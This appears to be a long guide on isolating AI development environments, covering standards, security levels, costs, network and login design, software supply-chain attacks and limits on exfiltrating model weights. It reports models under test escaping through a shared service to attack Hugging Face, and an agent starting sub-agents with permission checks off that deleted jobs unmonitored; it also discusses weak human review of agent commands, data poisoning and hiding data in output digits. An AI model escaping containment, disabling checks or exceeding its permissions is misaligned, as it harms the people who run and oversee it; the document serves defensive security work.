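Of the main documents, ETSI's standard EN 304 223 is the most specific about separate environments. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting standards. It binds a company only if a contract or regulation requires it. It doesn't apply to academics who build AI systems purely for research and will not deploy them.

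Principle 6 of the standard, on infrastructure, requires developers to:

- assess who can access their models, data and training pipelines, and choose suitable protections
- create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and give each user only the access they need
- keep training data that isn't based on public data only in the training and development environments
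- limit attacks through any interface they offer to customers
- publish a way for outsiders to report flaws
- prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery

The standard also recommends contracts with cloud providers that support these measures. Under its rule on training data, the example company could not use an office shared folder to store customer records for training. The standard does not require separate hardware or an air gap, so a company could comply by using separate networks, or perhaps well-enforced permissions alone.

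The NCSC's 2023 guidelines, which ETSI lists among its references for this principle, are non-binding advice from cybersecurity agencies in many countries. They recommend segregating environments that hold sensitive code or data, in both research and deployment, but do not specify how strong the barrier should be.

In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with part of it. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It expects them to protect models and physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access or release throughout the model's life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that each provider sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers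 it intends to stop, and that the right measures depend on that goal. RAND's method similarly starts with choosing the attacker. The chapter's security appendix covers the measures, including encryption, restricted interfaces, protection against insiders and a register of every place that holds unreleased weights.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

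California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later adjustments, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These large developers must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). SB 53 does not set a required security level, and companies may redact details for cybersecurity reasons, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Outsiders may therefore know that a company has a plan but be unable to judge it.

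A presidential order of 11 December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, but California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports. New York and Illinois have since also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

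The example company can estimate whether these thresholds affect it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is below both thresholds. The company would reach the European one at about 24 trillion tokens and the Californian one at about 240 trillion. For now, data protection law and promises to customers limit its choices more than AI law does.

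### Placing the example company's assets

Suppose that 10 TB of the company's 200 TB of training data comes from customers and the rest is public. The company expects attacks by criminals and perhaps by a rival, and it worries about a dishonest employee. It might decide as follows:

| Asset | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | SL2 in full, then the SL3 rules on copies | Central storage; no direct reading of the file; several people approve each copy |
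| Customer data | Tier 3 | No internet access; approved software only; managed laptops |
| Public data | Tier 0 for secrecy, with stricter control of changes | Anyone on the team can read it, but few can alter it; a record of where and when each item was collected |
| Code that can open the weights | Same as the weights | Two people approve each change |
| Other code and research notes | ISL2 | Shared only with teams that need them |

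Code that can open the weights needs the same protection as the weights, because an intruder who changes the code could make it copy the weights out. A dataset that combines customer and public data belongs in tier 3. The trained model may reveal something about the customers whose records went into it, so its weights need at least as much protection as those records. If the company keeps the 190 TB of public data separate until training, staff can do most of the collection and cleaning without tier 3 restrictions.

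### What each extra level costs

RAND suggests security team sizes for its levels but does not estimate what the levels cost. At SL1, one person may be enough. SL2 requires qualified people on call day and night, which takes about five people if someone is always on shift, though a contractor can do it. For SL3, RAND suggests at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, which means 30 people at the example company of 600. For SL4, it suggests about 100.

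The table assumes that each security specialist costs $200,000 a year. The research time lost is also an assumption, starting from the 20 minutes a day used earlier for separation. Buildings and equipment would cost extra.

| Level | Security team | Yearly staff cost | Time lost per researcher | Total for 30 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 1 | $0.2 million | Almost none | Almost none |
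| SL2 | 5 | $1 million | 20 minutes a day | 1.25 full-time jobs |
| SL3 | 30 | $6 million | 1 hour a day | 3.75 full-time jobs |
| SL4 | 100 | $20 million | 2 hours a day | 7.5 full-time jobs |

SL5 is missing because RAND gives no team size for it and a company of this kind could not reach it alone.

At SL3, the company would have one security specialist for every person who trains models. Researchers would also have to give up or rebuild some tools, because popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would wait at least 24 hours so several people could object. A fix that took three attempts would need three days instead of an afternoon. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the software review, and standard cloud services probably couldn't provide the required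 isolation.

Moving from SL2 to SL3 would require 25 more security staff, at an extra cost to the company of $5 million a year. If a theft would cost it $50 million, the move pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points, and lost research time raises that threshold. Few companies could estimate that chance confidently. The SL3 rules on copies are a better first step, because they need some engineering work and a little patience from researchers but not the extra staff.

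RAND generally recommends getting one level working well before spending on the next. The exception is a company that expects to need a much higher level within a few years, perhaps because its next model will interest a foreign government. It should start on whatever takes longest, such as a suitable building or specialised hardware, while it is still completing the lower levels.

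## Building the separate environment

Once the example company has decided how much protection each asset needs, it can start building the environment. It secures accounts first, then outer defenses such as the firewall, because a firewall gives little protection if an intruder can log in as the person who writes its rules.

### Accounts and the login system

The company can give researchers second accounts in the corporate directory or set up a separate directory for the AI development environment. With a shared directory, the company has only one system to patch, and people who leave lose all their access at once. A separate directory requires some duplicate administration but still protects the weights if an intruder takes over the corporate directory.

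Federation is a common compromise, in which the new environment accepts logins that the corporate directory has already checked. Researchers like it because they sign in only once. But it is no safer than a shared directory against an intruder who controls the corporate directory.

A separate directory creates the risk that accounts stay open after people leave. If the personnel department closes a leaver's corporate account and nobody tells the AI administrators, the leaver's account in the AI environment may keep working for months. To prevent this, the personnel system can send the AI environment a daily list of leavers. The list should be used only to close accounts, never to open them, so that someone who forged it could lock researchers out for a morning but could not use it to gain access.

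The NSA recommends login methods that resist phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. One such method is a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into the computer and responds only to the genuine site's address. A researcher may still type a password into a fake login page, but the attacker can't log in without the key.

### Administrator access

Administrators can change permissions, read storage and switch off logs. They should have separate accounts for this work and, as NSA advises, separate machines. The company also has to decide whether they hold these powers permanently or request them each time.

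Suppose four people administer the environment. With permanent powers, a stolen administrator login is dangerous at any hour:

4 × 8,760 hours = 35,040 hours a year

Four administrators with permanent administrative powers hold them for a combined 35,040 hours a year. If each needs the powers for only two hours a week, granting them only for those hours cuts the total to 416, or about 1.2%. An intruder who already controls an administrator's machine can wait for the next session, so a second person should approve each request.

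OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an access management system called AccessManager. Staff request access to a resource, and the people named in its policy approve or refuse. Access to sensitive resources expires after a set time, and access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from several people. OpenAI also had GPT-4 suggest suitable roles, so that staff would rely less on broad roles that grant more access than they need.

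If the approval system breaks down, nobody can get in to repair it. The company therefore needs an emergency account, with its security key in a safe and an alarm that goes off whenever anyone uses the account.

### Work machines

The cheapest option is to let researchers keep their office laptops and use a remote desktop, which shows them the screen of a computer inside the environment and sends it their typing. If the company disables copying and file transfer, the files stay inside. But an intruder who controls the laptop can see the same screen and type into the open session.

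A dedicated machine has no email or web browser and connects only to the gateway. This removes most of the ways an intruder could take it over. At an assumed $2,000 each, 30 machines cost $60,000, so the price may matter less than the nuisance of carrying two laptops.

A company can avoid the second laptop by reversing the remote desktop, so that the researcher works on the dedicated machine and opens email and the web in a remote session on an office computer. A malicious attachment then infects the office computer, and the attacker needs a flaw in the remote-desktop software to reach the dedicated machine. The researcher could still type secrets into an email, so this arrangement does not suit the most sensitive data.

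### Networks

Virtual networks on shared equipment are quick to set up but only as safe as the software that manages them. Separate switches and firewalls cost more and need their own administrators. In either case, the firewall should block every connection by default. Each exception should have a named owner and an expiry date so that exceptions don't accumulate.

The environment also needs internal divisions. NSA advises keeping the weights in a separate, highly restricted zone. A simple layout has four zones, for data preparation, training, testing and weights storage. The pipeline needs only four of the 12 possible data flows between them: from preparation to training, from training to weights storage and back, and from weights storage to testing. The firewall can block the other eight. An attacker who takes over a preparation machine with a malicious file then has no direct path to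 the weights.

### The computing cluster

A scheduler, such as Kubernetes, assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. Anyone who controls the scheduler can run code on all of them, so it needs the same protection as the administrator accounts.

The harder choice is how to confine unchecked code. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides up the hardware. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. But virtual machines start more slowly than containers, use more memory and make it harder to share graphics processors. A program called gVisor is a middle option. It intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself.

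The NSA accepts hardened containers or virtual machines. OpenAI used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks in 2024. Each run in its research environment still had its own container in July 2026, when models under test escaped through a shared software service and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a technical report that August, OpenAI announced that high-risk or untrusted model code must run in virtual machines. Two independent layers of network controls surround this code, one around the virtual machine and one in the wider cluster.

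An ordinary company can keep reviewed training code in containers, where it runs at full speed, but should use virtual machines for code that a model has written and for downloaded models that nobody has inspected. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also requires stronger isolation for programs that read a model's output, because malicious output could take them over.

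### Stored credentials

Organizations usually keep machine accounts' keys out of scripts by storing them in a vault, a server that releases each key only to the accounts entitled to it. The separate environment needs its own vault, because the administrators of a corporate vault could read every key in it.

Temporary keys are better still. The scheduler identifies the job requesting access, and the job receives a token that expires after an hour. The token in Microsoft's GitHub link, by comparison, worked for nearly three years. But jobs then depend on the service that issues the tokens. A three-month training run would need about 2,160 tokens, so the program has to renew them automatically and tolerate a short outage.

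### Monitoring

The corporate security team may already have people on call at night, which a separate team for 30 researchers could hardly justify. But if the corporate team installs its usual monitoring software inside the environment, anyone who takes over that software may gain control of the machines it runs on. It is safer to send the corporate team a copy of the logs over a one-way connection and keep the originals inside the environment, in storage where entries can be added but not changed.

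The logs should cover logins, permission changes, new network connections and every read of the weights. Gaps in coverage can be harmful, as an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The monitoring did not cover any of these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

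### Three complete designs

Most of these choices are about how much the environment still depends on corporate IT. The build times below are rough estimates for a company the size of the example.

| | Separate cloud account with private networks | Separate login domain with dedicated machines | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Corporate login, through federation | Its own directory | Its own directory, usable only on site |
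| Work machines | Office laptops with remote desktops | Dedicated laptops | Fixed machines in guarded rooms |
| Way in and out | Short list of permitted connections | One gateway | Media that people carry |
| Intruder it stops | One on an ordinary office laptop | Also one who controls the corporate directory | Also one with a flaw in the gateway |
| Main weakness left | Corporate directory; top-level cloud administrators | Gateway; the environment's own administrators | Staff; carried media; tampered equipment |
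| Time to build | Weeks | Three to six months | A year or more |

Cloud providers attach permissions and bills to accounts. Systems in one account can't use systems in another unless someone allows it, so a separate account gives a small company a real boundary for little work. But the company usually owns all its accounts through one top-level account, and whoever administers that account may be able to enter the rest.

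The separate login domain suits a company worried about criminals taking over its whole corporate network. A company that already uses the cloud design can switch to it by keeping the private networks and replacing the login system and the laptops.

An air gap makes sense only for assets that a state might want, or where the law requires one. Security updates reach an air-gapped system only when someone carries them in, and a system that nobody has updated for a year has little defence against a malicious file on the next disk someone brings in.

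### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for an air-gapped AI environment in which a laboratory could protect its models from the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, drew up the plan. It wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The standard adds to a US government catalogue of security controls, and a laboratory would also need most of the existing high-security controls. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

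The outer layer is the air-gapped SL5 Network, where staff develop, train and use the protected models. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, as long as every site meets the same standards.

This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks for the systems that need to read the weights directly to train, adapt and run the models or to study their inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers use encrypted disks.

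Staff test and sign each program before it runs in an enclave, and the AI chips reject anything without a valid signature. Researchers therefore can't write and run code there interactively, which would rule out much of their ordinary work. Under the draft's design, they do this work on the wider network, where experiments, including those the AI models devise themselves, run in confined machines with few privileges.

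Two people must authorise critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five grades of vetting. The whole network, including every access point, must be inside shielded areas called Red Zones, which are built to standards based on those for US intelligence facilities. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden there, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter without an escort, so it seems that each researcher must either pass the strictest vetting or work alongside someone who has. That would be awkward for the example company's 30 researchers and very hard for a laboratory with hundreds.

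Thiergart and colleagues leave several problems unsettled. Private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, so SL5 may be impossible without government help. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. It is also unclear whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state, and without such links it may be impossible to train one model across several sites. Machines training a model together normally exchange updates after every step, which means 8,640 exchanges a day if a step takes ten seconds. For reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the draft speculates that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on disks.

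The draft also leaves more practical questions open, including how much data may leave an enclave and whether each enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack. It lets companies certify their own facilities but does not settle whether this provides meaningful assurance. Suitable chips may not be ready in time. The draft has no measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to escape, although many of its defences against states would help.

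### What developers have published about their own systems

When Meta announced its AI Research SuperCluster in January 2022, it described a system with no direct connections to or from the internet. Traffic could come only from Meta's production data centres, so the cluster's isolation depended partly on the security of those data centres.

The setup OpenAI described in 2024 is closer to the cloud design. OpenAI ran its research systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud, blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, and used private connections to cloud services to keep that list short. Where research needed exceptions, OpenAI allowed them with extra safeguards. It withheld the details of its detection systems.

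The July 2026 attack exposed a weakness in this approach. The test runs had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did, and OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough. The company has since been restricting, isolating or replacing those services. It has also added controls to stop a compromised job from changing its own network boundary.

These changes interrupted research. OpenAI paused runs of its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August, it still had to move a significant number of jobs for its Astra model to more secure systems. It estimated that the new system for monitoring the models' activity would add about 20% to the computing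 power needed to run them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls for protecting its model weights, including approval by two people, a list of permitted programs, device checks, separate network segments and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. The company designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that exploit newly discovered flaws, which Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the controls, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are. It runs cybersecurity tests on dedicated infrastructure that has no access to its sensitive internal systems.

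In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that air-gapped networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow staff down, though it had not focused on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published its measurements of the slowdown, which other companies would want to see.

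### Hidden links that undo the separation

An environment can have its own directory, laptops and firewall and still depend on corporate IT through a tool that nobody thought of as a connection. Routine IT tools often create the less secure copies and logins that RAND lists as attack routes.

| Hidden link | How it undoes the separation | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared administrators | One stolen login or infected laptop opens both sides | The same names on both lists of administrators; password resets that go to a corporate mailbox |
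| Backup systems | The backup server can read everything and keeps copies in corporate IT | The environment's machines in the corporate backup console; a regular transfer about the size of the weights |
| Build servers, which assemble and install software | Anyone who changes the build instructions can run code in the environment | A key to the cluster in the build server's settings; installations that start from a corporate address |
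| Device-management tools, which set up and update laptops | Their administrators can install any program on a dedicated machine | Dedicated machines in the corporate device list; management software on a supposedly separate laptop |

An organisation can fix the weaknesses in a build server and keep using it. OpenAI restricted who could create or start the automated builds for its infrastructure and required several people to approve changes to the code those builds installed. A company with a separate environment should go further and run a second build server there to fetch reviewed code from corporate IT.

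To find links that are not in the table, the security team can start from the weights storage and identify who can change it, which might be four administrators. The team then asks who can reset those administrators' passwords, manage their laptops or change the software on them. If any of these chains leads to corporate IT, the separation depends on the corporate accounts or systems the team finds there.

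Suppliers can also be part of the chain, so a company that checks only its own network can miss a route in. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to some of its models, including Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they could access that model for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

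### Building the second design at the example company

The example company chooses a separate login domain with dedicated machines. The cloud design would leave its corporate directory in control, and an air gap would cost more than the threat from its likely attackers justifies.

The new directory has accounts for 34 people, the 30 who train models and four administrators. Of the 400 machine accounts, 70 have access to the pipeline, and 25 of those have no known owner or have not been used for a year. The company closes those 25 and replaces the other 45 with new accounts and new keys, since someone may have copied the old keys. The remaining 330 stay in corporate IT.

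The company buys 38 laptops, including four spares, for $76,000. It installs its own switches and firewall and sets up the four zones described above, plus a fifth for preparing the 10 TB of customer data. Engineers reinstall the software on the training machines before connecting them, because an intruder who already had access to those machines could otherwise get into the new environment.

For the first two weeks, the firewall records unlisted connections without blocking them, and the weights stay where they are. The log shows the corporate backup server trying to contact the new storage every night. It also shows the new laptops contacting the corporate device-management server, because the supplier registers every laptop the company buys with that server. The engineers set up a separate backup system and remove the laptops from the corporate tool. They also discover that one of the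 new environment's four administrators runs the corporate directory, so the company gives the administrator role to someone else.

The engineers then turn on blocking and move the data. At 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25 GB per second, the training data takes nearly two days:

200,000 GB ÷ 1.25 GB per second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

Copying the 140 GB of weights would take less than two minutes at the same speed. If the firewall were left open for 15 minutes during the move, a thief would have time to steal them, so the engineers move the weights last, after checking that the firewall rules work.

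If two engineers spend three months on the project at $200,000 a year each, their time costs $100,000. With the laptops and an assumed $80,000 for network equipment, the total is $256,000, about a quarter of the yearly cost of the five-person security team at SL2.

The engineers must still delete the remaining copies of the weights from the old storage and the shared folders. The corporate backup keeps everything for 90 days, so the company must also either remove the weights from the backup by hand or protect the backup server as part of the AI development environment until the 90 days are over.

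## Controlling what enters and leaves

The example company's researchers could not work for long in the new environment if its firewall blocked every connection. Training code depends on outside software, whose developers keep releasing security fixes. Researchers need new datasets and want to compare their model with other people's. Test results have to reach managers, and finished weights have to reach the servers that answer customers. Even designs for extreme security leave some openings. For example, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes "green lines" for limited remote connections in the plan for its isolated prototype.

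The company therefore keeps a few guarded routes. It checks what comes in mainly for malicious content. It controls what goes out mainly by destination and quantity, because a thief can disguise the content.

### How a software package gets in

Outside software first goes to a separate staging area, where programs and staff check it before admitting it. Researchers request new packages instead of downloading them.

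A machine in the staging area then fetches the package. It works from a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the code needs, including the packages that those packages need. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, points out that a plain list of names and version numbers is not a lock file, because without hashes nobody can tell whether a file has changed.

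Next, the machine verifies the hash and the source. A matching hash proves the file is the one somebody chose earlier. For a new version, it proves only that the download arrived intact, so the company also needs evidence of where the version came from. Some packages carry a signed record that links them to their source code and the system that built them. A simpler test is to check the project's public code page for a matching release. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that malicious versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Axios, had no matching release.

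Scanners then check for known malware, unfamiliar network addresses and code that runs during installation. They should run on a disposable virtual machine that holds no keys, because the files may be malicious and the scanners are also third-party software.

The package then waits a few days, in case someone elsewhere finds a problem with it, and the staging machine scans it again at the end.

Finally, the staging area copies the package to the package mirror, from which all other machines install software. Many mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request. It is safer to disable this feature and have the staging area deliver files to the mirror, so that training jobs never connect to a server with its own internet access. The staging area also records each package's source, hash and approver, which auditors will need to trace the pipeline's dependencies.

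The company can follow the same steps for outside models. It should prefer file formats that hold only numbers, because loading a file in some older formats can run code.

### Would waiting have stopped the LiteLLM attack?

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, sometimes unknowingly, because other AI tools depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. They had probably stolen the publishing credentials through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process.

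The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Installing one of the two versions was enough to trigger the malware, even if no program ever used the package.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI counts 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison cites an independent count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. LiteLLM also warned anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 that day, which gives a cautious upper figure of 5 hours 21 minutes.

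A waiting period blocks an attack if the package index removes the malicious version before the period ends. The margin is the waiting period minus the time until removal:

| Waiting period | Margin on PyPI's timing | Margin on LiteLLM's widest window | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 21 h 28 min | 18 h 39 min | Yes |
| Three days | 69 h 28 min | 66 h 39 min | Yes |
| Seven days | 165 h 28 min | 162 h 39 min | Yes |

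A one-day delay would have stopped this attack and a related one on the telnyx package, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes.

A lock file would also have protected against the LiteLLM attack. LiteLLM's official container image fixes the exact versions of its dependencies, and the attack did not affect it. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. But someone eventually has to update every lock file, and a waiting period protects the company when they do.

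One reason to wait longer than a day is that luck had a lot to do with the discovery. The malware had a bug that kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, published by Trend Micro, which sells security products, argues that nobody would have noticed the theft without that bug. FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the malware to PyPI, on the day of the attack, but a quieter program might well have lasted longer. If every company waited, fewer users would stumble on malware early. Security researchers would still scan new uploads, though, and reports from trusted researchers led PyPI's system to quarantine telnyx automatically.

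Three days is a reasonable setting for the example company, since it holds a Friday release until Monday, when more people are looking. Seven days adds some margin but delays every routine update by a week.

None of these periods would stop a patient attacker. Willison summarises a survey by Filippo Valsorda of 18 open-source compromises from 2024 and 2025. In three of them, a maintainer had handed control to someone who later proved untrustworthy. A person in that position can add code that does nothing suspicious for months.

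Waiting also delays security fixes, and an unpatched flaw may be more dangerous than a new release. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. The example company could admit a fix the same day if an independent advisory describes the flaw and an engineer has read the changes. The release's own description isn't enough, because an attacker can call malware an urgent fix.

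The company should start the waiting period when each file is uploaded, not on the release date, since an attacker with stolen credentials might add a file to an old and trusted release. PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old in July 2026, but a company that waits three days from the release date could still admit a file added on the tenth day.

Most of the common installation tools, including Python's pip and JavaScript's npm, now support waiting periods. But a pip user can override the setting with one option, so the company should enforce the period in the staging area rather than rely on the settings on 30 laptops.

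### How far to trust the screening of training data

Datasets go through staging too, but the checks are much less reliable than those for software packages. An expert can usually tell whether a package contains malware by reading it, but planted training text may look like any other web page and do harm only in combination with thousands of similar pages.

The draft SL5 standard requires all outside data to go first to a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools scan it for poisoned examples, attempts to get round a model's safeguards and inputs crafted to mislead the model. Data that passes may move on, and the rest stays in quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the tools work. The rules cover anything a model might read, including test questions, prompts, code, configuration files, images and sound. Thiergart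 and colleagues include code partly because an attacker could write it to mislead an AI model that reviews code for security.

Screening datasets for planted items should catch known tricks and clumsy attempts, so it is worth doing. It probably won't stop a sophisticated attacker, though, and a clean result is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. Nobody knows how many planted items the screening tools have missed, which makes their performance hard to measure. Laboratories should also invest in research on detection.

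Human review can't fill the gap for large datasets. Suppose the example company's 190 TB of public data consists of web pages of 5 KB each, and the tools wrongly flag one page in a thousand:

190 TB ÷ 5 KB = 38 billion pages, of which 38 million flagged

A reviewer who reads 500 pages a day would need 76,000 working days, or more than 300 years. The company would do better to discard everything flagged, which removes 0.1% of the data, and have someone read a few hundred of the discarded pages to learn what the tools are flagging. It can spend more time reviewing each page of the 10 TB of customer data, where each record may matter.

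The records kept in staging are more dependable than the screening. Hashes show whether anyone has changed the data since it arrived, and a record of each item's source lets the company later remove data from a bad source and retrain. Unless it has good evidence otherwise, the company should assume that a model trained on public data may contain something planted, and limit what the model can do without supervision.

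### Choosing where data may go and who approves it

An allow-list contains the outside addresses that machines in the environment may contact, and the firewall blocks all others. This would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out stolen credentials even after it was installed, because the address it used would not have been on the list. The list has to give exact addresses, because a rule that accepts anything containing "litellm", or a person who skims the log, might let a lookalike address through.

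Allow-lists are weaker when many customers share a permitted address. If the example company allows connections to a cloud storage service, an intruder could upload the weights to their own account on that service. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it uses its cloud providers' policy controls to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security boundary. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen login from their own computer.

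When files have to go to people outside the environment, the company can require someone other than the researcher to inspect each one first. This release check works well only when there are few files. In the same report, Anthropic describes how staff review commands written by Claude Code, its programming agent, before the commands run. The reviews seem weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful. A release checker who approves harmless files all day is likely to become less careful too.

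Suppose each of the example company's 30 researchers sends out ten files a day. One person checking all 300 files at two minutes each would need ten hours, which is more than a working day, and none of the checks would be thorough. The company could instead let small text files leave automatically, up to a daily total, and send only large or unusual files to a person. If that leaves 15 files, the checker can spend half an hour on each and finish in seven and a half hours.

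Even a careful checker can miss hidden data. A table of 10,000 test results, each printed with 13 more digits than anyone needs, can hide about 54 KB. Rounding the numbers before release removes any data hidden in those digits, whether or not the checker would have noticed it.

### Capping how much can leave

A limit on how much data can leave works even when an intruder has fooled both the allow-list and the checker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method. The limit is practical because, as Roy Rinberg and his co-authors write, "model weights are very large, text outputs are small".

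The time a theft takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The example company's 140 GB of weights is 1,120 billion bits:

1,120 billion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

1,120 billion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 1,120,000 seconds, or about 13 days

An ordinary office connection may run at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), fast enough that the theft could finish before anyone reads the first alarm. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), it would take almost two weeks, giving the security team time to notice the constant traffic.

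That assumes the thief sends the original file through one connection. The compressed copy described earlier takes up about 36 GB, and an intruder may find more than one way out:

| Limit on each route | 140 GB, one route | 36 GB, one route | 36 GB, four routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3.3 days | 20 hours |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 130 days | 33 days | 8 days |

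Compressing the file and sending it over four routes cuts the transfer time from 13 days to less than one. The limit therefore has to apply to the total from all routes, including backups, log transfers and remote-desktop sessions. Compression may also improve. If a model still worked at one bit per parameter, its weights would take up 8.75 GB and could leave through a single 1 Mbit/s connection in about 19 hours.

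*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes setting the upload limit to the minimum that legitimate users need. It also suggests limiting transfers inside the environment. The machines that hold the weights would send only the model's raw answers to a second set of machines, which would combine them with images or other material and send them to users. An intruder on the second set could then extract data from the machines holding the weights only as fast as answers normally flow. The paper also studies ways to make weights harder to compress and to mark them so that the owner can trace a stolen copy.

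The lowest workable limit depends on how much data the company has to send. If its public service gives 100,000 answers a day of 2 KB each, it sends 200 MB a day. A thief using that entire allowance would need 180 days to remove 36 GB of compressed weights, and customers would complain long before then because they would get no answers. With 10 million answers a day, the service needs 20 GB a day, which would let the thief remove the same weights in under two days, so the limit gives very little protection to a small model with many customers.

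Compressing the answers helps, since text shrinks far more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further by proposing a design in which the most capable model sends no text. A weaker model writes the full reply and sends yes-or-no questions to the stronger one, which can return only a fixed number of bits. If each reply used ten answers, sending out 36 GB would take 28.8 billion replies, or about 79 years at a million replies a day. A company would have to test whether the replies were good enough for its customers.

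Limiting the bandwidth of the whole service does not prevent someone from copying the model's behaviour. A rival can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. A million answers of 2 KB each come to 2 GB, which passes through a 1 Mbit/s connection in under four and a half hours, and the rival may obtain them as a paying customer. The imitation will probably be worse than the original. The company can make copying harder by limiting how much each customer may ask and by looking for accounts that question the model systematically.

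### Limits at Anthropic and in the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth as part of more than 100 security controls for its more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the limits apply to the secure environments that hold model weights, and its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed.

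To set a limit, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company saw the limits as preparation in case it later had to move its weights to air-gapped networks.

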